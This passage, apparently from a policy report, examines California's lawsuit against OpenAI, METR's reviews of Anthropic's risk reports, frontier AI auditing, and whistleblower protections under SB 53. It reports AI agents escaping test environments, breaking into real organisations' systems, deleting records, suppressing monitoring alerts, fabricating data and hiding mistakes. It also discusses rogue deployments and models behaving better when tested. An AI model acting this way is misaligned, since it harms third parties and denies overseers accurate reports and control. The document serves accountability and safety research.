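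The two totals may also group events differently. The Hugging Face case and the six September cases make seven, so a count of 27 must include later disclosures or treat some cases as several incidents. One September case covered uploads on two occasions months apart. The number 27 also appears in the September disclosures, but there it refers to summaries in which one model had written improper instructions, not to incidents.

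Timing could explain some of the difference, because OpenAI's framework allows longer investigations and delays when other organisations are involved. But that would be a weaker excuse for an incident that staff had understood for months.

A single list of incidents could resolve most of this if it gave the date of each one, the model, the boundary it crossed, any effect outside the company, when staff discovered it and when OpenAI disclosed it. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories agreed to give the FDA a full list of its studies after a senator offered to issue a subpoena. California says OpenAI has received subpoenas and still has not provided a full list of its incidents. According to the state, the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

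### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity since July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which OpenAI gave to CNBC. In it, OpenAI lists a technical report, a separate independent report it commissioned, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

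The first point has some merit. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents, so it would be unfair to treat escaped agents as proof that OpenAI was unusually reckless. But sharing a problem with the whole industry does not excuse a company for describing its own controls inaccurately.

The disclosures since July are real evidence of openness. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so the public has an account besides OpenAI's. This helps OpenAI more against the charge that it hid what happened afterwards than against the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. Chen had also conceded to Fried and Sabin that OpenAI had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents, though he added that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

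The two sides contradict each other about whether OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI may have had good reasons to redact some documents, such as protecting other companies or not revealing weaknesses that attackers could use. A judge could compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over. The statement, as Smalley and Boone quote it, does not address the figures of 80 and 27.

Bonta repeated his main accusation in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered the newsletter the next day and did not report a ruling.

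### Why California chose these laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by companies in general. Unlike the federal misconduct rule and the False Claims Act, it applies even when no federal money is involved.

"Fraudulent" has a broad meaning in this law. The state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement. The law therefore suits cases of careless misrepresentation better than a misconduct rule does. OpenAI can still argue that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false, or that it was describing its goals. The ban on unlawful practices also lets the state base claims on breaches of other laws, which could include California's own statute on frontier AI.

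The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI made a false statement, so it could win this claim even if all of OpenAI's assurances were accurate. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

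California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous business practices before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. But lead paint was in a great many houses, whereas the intrusion into Hugging Face exposed five datasets. California also alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government health databases. To win, the state will probably have to persuade the court that these incidents show a continuing danger to the wider public.

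The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw each misleading statement. The orders could still matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

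The lawsuit gives the state another way to get records. Each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, and a judge can rule on any refusal. This may be more useful than the verdict to an outsider trying to compare OpenAI's statements with its logs.

Other states also accuse OpenAI of deception. By October 2026, at least eight were suing it over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Those cases concern ChatGPT's effects on users rather than OpenAI's testing of its models.

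### Who can check the new controls

Two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

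During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors all their activity, because it doesn't yet trust them to behave safely. The review before internal use matters because employees' agents can reach the internet, company messages and source code. Models must pass through further testing before public release, and outsiders must also test the most capable ones.

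OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case at least makes a company write down why it thinks a model is safe, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step. But if the incident list behind it is incomplete, the argument may look convincing and still be wrong.

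Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring has improved since July, when the company heard about the attack from the victim. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its own monitors detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. But the detection and response times come from OpenAI, and its figures can't include incidents that nobody detected.

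Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group can check decisions at each stage. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees those decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The committee is therefore more than a formality, but it sits within one of the two organisations California is suing, so it can't offer an outsider's judgement.

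On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as the first to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. The arrangements cover a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Talking to employees could be particularly useful, because an assessor who sees only selected documents may not know what is missing.

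The assessors would be most useful if they could choose which logs to examine and publish conclusions that OpenAI disliked. The Karolinska Institute commissioned an outside expert to investigate Paolo Macchiarini and then overruled the expert's findings. OpenAI's assessors could be overruled in the same way if the company controls the final report. They would also need the full incident list to check whether 27 was a fair public count. Hugging Face could examine its own systems, and California can ask a court for OpenAI's records, but ordinary readers of a system card can do neither.

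### When a model makes up the data

Two of the September incidents involved fabrication by models rather than people. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes, invent missing historical data and conceal differences between versions of a source. In the other incident, a model made up company earnings that it needed but could not find. Fried and Sabin do not report that any of this data ended up in a published safety result.

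Developers already use models to run safety tests and grade the transcripts, so a model could fabricate results without any employee being dishonest. Suppose a model has to grade 1,000 conversations, fails to open 200 of them and invents the missing grades. The developer might then publish a false average. Under the federal definition of misconduct, an investigator would have to ask what the people involved knew. If they had no reason to suspect the model, the false average would be an honest error.

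That excuse gets weaker as companies learn more about how their models behave. OpenAI has now told the public that its models sometimes invent data. An employee who publishes a model's figures without checking them could therefore look reckless, as the researcher Kreipke did when he relied on a laboratory's disorganised records. Even where the federal rule doesn't apply, the Unfair Competition Law could cover a false figure in OpenAI's advertising or safety claims, whether a person or a model invented it.

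Some parts of the investigation would be easier than in a biology laboratory. If the developer had kept the model and its instructions, investigators could run the same task a thousand times and see how often it made up an answer, which nobody could do with Hwang's technicians. The transcript might also show the model's reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that before releasing a model, OpenAI checks how easy it is to monitor, since a model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

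Other parts would be harder. Investigators can interview a technician and check her account against her colleagues', but a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be another fabrication. Copies of the same model can make the same mistake, so having one check another is not an independent review. Agents inside OpenAI have also been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so a missing alert does not show that nothing happened.

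A log of the original transcripts that neither the tested model nor the grading model can change would help here too. Someone outside the evaluation team could then choose a sample of the reported grades and read the conversation behind each one. In the example of the 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one the grader had never opened.

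## Anthropic's risk reports and their review by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims since 2025. Its reviews are the most developed example of outsiders checking a frontier AI developer. At first METR read Anthropic's reports and asked questions, but since October 2026 six of its staff have had access to the company's internal tools, much as employees do. METR has usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it has become more critical of the company's reasoning.

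### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They considered whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

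Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. The final report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) both came out on 28 October. In those ten weeks, METR read the full text, including the parts Anthropic planned to remove, and a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

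METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities METR was worried about. METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good method because it might expose a false answer. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, though a single interview is weak evidence.

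METR's questions did lead to one important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. That reasoning is less informative if the company has trained the model on what to write in it. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. The original answer would have misled readers, even though nobody had necessarily lied.

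Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. It based this partly on an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms. METR learned how Anthropic had made the estimate but could not check the figures.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons applied, whether it had balanced secrecy and openness reasonably, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. The redactions were small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR thought they were justified. It also confirmed that the public version marked each one, so readers knew Anthropic had not altered the rest of the text.

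METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, but METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident in its alignment tests, because a model may recognise a test and behave better. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers.

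### Three more reviews in the spring of 2026

In March METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the 11 February version and the other a 3 March revision. METR told readers to rely on the earlier review because it described the report as METR had first received it. This precaution was useful because if a company can correct its report before the reviewer publishes, readers may see only a clean report and an approving review, and never learn how many faults the company had missed.

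METR again had access to unredacted material. It received five passages in the February report that the public could not read (METR, 2026), and had similar access for the March version (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught and suspected that there might be more, but could not establish how much the tests had missed.

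METR also admitted that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable to consider, but it showed only that no one had noticed a major incident, and Anthropic later found that it had missed some things.

By May METR was reviewing a different argument, the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR used non-public material from Anthropic, including some from an earlier review. It again published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report (METR, 2026).

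That month METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

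None of the companies could veto the report. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But the companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

The companies could also leave the pilot without anyone being told, at any point before they approved the release of their information. A company that expected a damaging finding could therefore have withdrawn, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It attributed some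 of its choices to the need for good relations with the companies.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

On 30 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic published a review of its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden text on a fictional target's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

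Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to report quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

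Anthropic's staff found the missing set in August because they had to gather transcripts to give to METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and broke into other organisations' systems. METR did not find the error, and there is no sign that it asked about those particular files.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and records from training. The search had two stages:

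1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. But Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. Any transcript the initial scan failed to flag went unread at the second stage. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not help much, because the four incidents involved only seven test runs. An outside auditor could instead add transcripts of invented break-ins, without telling the people running the search, and count how many they find.

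The September assessment also corrected Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents. In July the company had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to its surroundings as a simulation. Within six weeks, after more experiments, Anthropic decided that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It conceded that Claude's statements were not enough evidence for such strong claims about what Claude believed.

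The January break-in also affects how much weight to give METR's March review. The public version of Opus 4.6 had indeed been in use for weeks without a known major incident, but an early version had already attacked a real target during testing. METR didn't know this, and apparently neither did Anthropic. The break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, although METR had recommended better incident records the previous autumn.

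Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. This gave METR far better access than a reviewer has with only a written report, because it could look for cases the company had not mentioned.

### The August report and METR's harshest verdict

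On 14 August, Anthropic published its next risk report, which covers February to July 2026 and runs to 186 pages. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect misuse. As a result, it changed an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

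On misalignment, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all settings, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may have caught some mistakes but was not independent.

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently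 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk is low matters because models keep improving. If effective safeguards kept the risk low, more capable models might be safe too, provided the safeguards kept up. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, each improvement weakens the argument.

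The review also shows how a redaction can mislead. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, possibly for good reasons. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Marking where text was removed does not solve this problem, because readers can't tell whether the missing text would reassure or worry them.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its statements against transcripts or test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. The company removed nothing, and METR made only small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review, but readers might not have known if it had blocked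 one.

### Employee-like access from October 2026

Anthropic had already promised better terms in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started to receive this access. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

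EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still reject those conclusions, as the Karolinska Institute rejected Bengt Gerdin's finding of misconduct by Paolo Macchiarini.

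Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. METR is allowed to tell readers that the company has done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material, so it can object in public even when it can't reveal the evidence. In the May pilot, a company could leave without METR telling anyone. If Anthropic stopped the new arrangement, people would probably notice and ask why, because the company has announced METR's presence.

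METR published its first two assessments with this deeper access on 5 November. Both concern the automation of AI research, which could make dangerous abilities arrive sooner than anyone had prepared for. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, so it could challenge Anthropic's judgement as well as its reasoning.

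The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new terms. It reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

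Much of the missing evidence was also open to several interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to weigh it. This makes the redactions more serious. Readers lose little by trusting an expert's summary when the evidence points clearly one way, but here other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had been able to see the evidence.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

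METR does not charge Anthropic for its reviews. It says it is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it free access to models and credits for using them. In August 2026 METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It is therefore less financially dependent on AI companies than a commercial auditor is on its clients. But METR needs the companies' models and internal data to do its work, and it can't buy these elsewhere.

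Anthropic chooses its evaluators and says they should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but the company wrote them and decides who meets them. A developer could follow both and still pick the most sympathetic candidate, or ask a good evaluator a narrow question, as Duke University did with its outside statisticians.

Anthropic can also end METR's access, and no known law requires it to let METR stay. The agreement to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents initially ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but that statement does not oblige it to do so.

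Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. This is correct, and it makes the comparison misleading, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR can still publish criticism that embarrasses Anthropic, which may be enough to change a decision, but it can't order the company to delay a model or hand over a document.

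### Frontier AI Auditing and its four levels

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for making such checks more rigorous. They want independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the companies' practices against relevant standards. They argue that greater openness is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some of the information secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret it. The auditors would therefore need secure access to non-public material.

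"Audit" can mean anything from a week of reading to years of inspection, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access to non-public information, which is roughly what the best outside evaluations offered at the time. At level 2, they get more access, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification. Level 4 is supposed to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors, and would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

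METR's reviews of the risk reports, including the 2025 pilot, fit level 1. The review of 20 October ranks lowest in that level because METR saw only a report. The four-company study had one feature of level 2, since METR looked at how each company used and monitored its models internally, but it ranks no higher because companies could leave silently, which gave them too much control. The embedded work since October 2026 comes close to level 2 because METR can use internal tools and talk to staff, so it no longer depends only on what Anthropic chooses to write down.

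METR's work has not reached the higher levels. Six people can't watch a whole company continuously, and they can't be sure they have seen every relevant system. In the case of the missing transcripts, Anthropic was trying to be thorough and still did not know that its first search was incomplete. A company that wanted to hide something would be much harder to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that verification should be the main goal yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Scientists also lack settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside groups produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

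Cotra is right about broad claims such as "the risk is low". But Anthropic and OpenAI also make many specific claims, such as how many incidents they have had or which version of a model they tested, and an auditor with access to the logs could check those now. Most of the misrepresentation in the biomedical cases involved specific claims like these, such as the number of cell lines or the weight of a rat.

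### Security, cost and capture

Giving outsiders access to a developer's secrets increases the risk that those secrets will be leaked or stolen. METR (2026) says it sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

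Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should reduce this risk, because the most sensitive data can stay on the company's systems. But it could also let the company see which files the evaluators open, so employees might be reluctant to send them evidence through that equipment. Evaluators need a way to talk to staff that the employer can't monitor, and the private interviews in the 2025 pilot were a start.

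The cost is harder to judge, since neither organisation has published the price of a review. Much of the work falls on the developer's staff, who must answer questions and collect records while preparing new models. Some of that work would be worth doing even without a review, as the discovery of the fourth incident shows. A sensible compromise would be to check a few important claims thoroughly, including some the developer doesn't know in advance will be checked, and to skip minor ones.

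There may not be enough qualified people, even with funding. When the FDA set up its programme to inspect research in the 1970s, Congress approved 606 posts for it. METR has six people at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help only if they knew how to test frontier models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

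A small field also makes it easier for a company to capture its evaluators, meaning that they come to share its outlook or become reluctant to offend it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor, who could not normally examine the accounts of someone they had lived with or dated.

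The content of METR's reviews is the best answer to this charge. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and suggested that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would not have done. METR also has a policy on conflicts of interest and says it will disclose any that it can't remove. But it has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of the May report, and outsiders can't judge how often friendship or caution has led it to soften its wording.

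Cotra proposes publishing enough evidence for other scientists to evaluate the evaluators. If they could see what METR saw, they could spot an overly friendly judgement, and companies would gain less from hiring a lenient reviewer. METR tried to do this in its report on the Hugging Face incident, although it did not release its prompts or code. It could not do so in November because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic and given the same unredacted material, could check METR's judgement without making the secrets public.

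## Legal protection for insiders and penalties for false statements at AI developers

Outside evaluators such as METR can miss a misleading safety result if the developer doesn't show them the relevant records. The people who ran the test know the result, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

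William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that September that departing staff who refused to sign the agreement would lose all their equity. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone they had signed it. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud against investors, that OpenAI required staff to get permission before giving information to federal officials and to give up any whistleblower reward. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed its agreements.

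In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that new legislation was necessary.

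### Dangerous but legal conduct

Suppose an engineer in 2024 believed that her company was about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No American law required the company to hold it back. Most state whistleblower laws protect workers who report violations of the law, so if the company fired her for warning the government, she would have had trouble showing that she qualified. Federal laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they are government employees.

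Existing law covered false safety results somewhat better than dangerous releases, because deceiving customers or investors was already illegal. But an employee would have had to work out which fraud law applied to a system card and whether anyone had relied on it. California has since made this easier by directly banning certain false statements about AI risk.

### What SB 53 forbids

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

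The law bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a careless false statement can break the law even if nobody meant to deceive. The federal research misconduct rule, by contrast, requires at least recklessness.

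The ban covers a narrower range of subjects. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The ban would probably cover a false result from a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. It probably would not cover a false figure for how often a model flatters its users, although California's general law against deceptive business practices might.

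A large developer releasing a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which would let the attorney general check what it had removed. Unlike Good Laboratory Practice, which requires laboratories to keep raw data, the law does not require developers to keep the test transcripts.

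Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court treated each misleading document as a separate violation, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine.

### Which incidents developers must report

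Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
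- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These definitions may not have required OpenAI to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the last category seems relevant, and it requires a model to deceive its developer as well as escape. OpenAI's later disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts seems closer to what the legislature intended. A company could therefore obey the reporting rule without the public learning about many of its incidents.

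Large developers must also send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. The office keeps these confidential. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

No penalty under SB 53 is known as of early December 2026. The watchdog group that criticised OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February alleged that the company broke this law by not following its own framework. OpenAI denied the allegation. The main claims in California's November suit against OpenAI rest on older laws.

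### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 gives its special protection to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employer may not punish such a person, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting to:

- the attorney general
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

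To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on false statements. An employee who reports a misleading system card can rely on the second ground, which does not require a belief that the developer's activities are dangerous.

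Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Someone who reports must get monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. This improves on Duke University's handling of the medical student Bradford Perez, whose complaint went to the senior scientist responsible for the work, although the company still does the investigating.

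An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. But SB 53 might not have helped her, because such concerns about children's safety would not normally meet its threshold for a catastrophe.

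The law would not have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem either. It stops a company from using contracts to block reports to the listed recipients, but he wanted to be free to speak publicly. Its definition of a covered employee does not mention former staff. The San Francisco Public Press also notes that the law does not mention the loss of equity, although an employee could argue that taking away equity because of a protected report is retaliation.

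### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people than the final version. The California Legislature's analysis of one draft refers to employees and contractors. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments limited the protection to employees in safety roles and removed contractors, advisers and board members. The final version also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for third-party audits.

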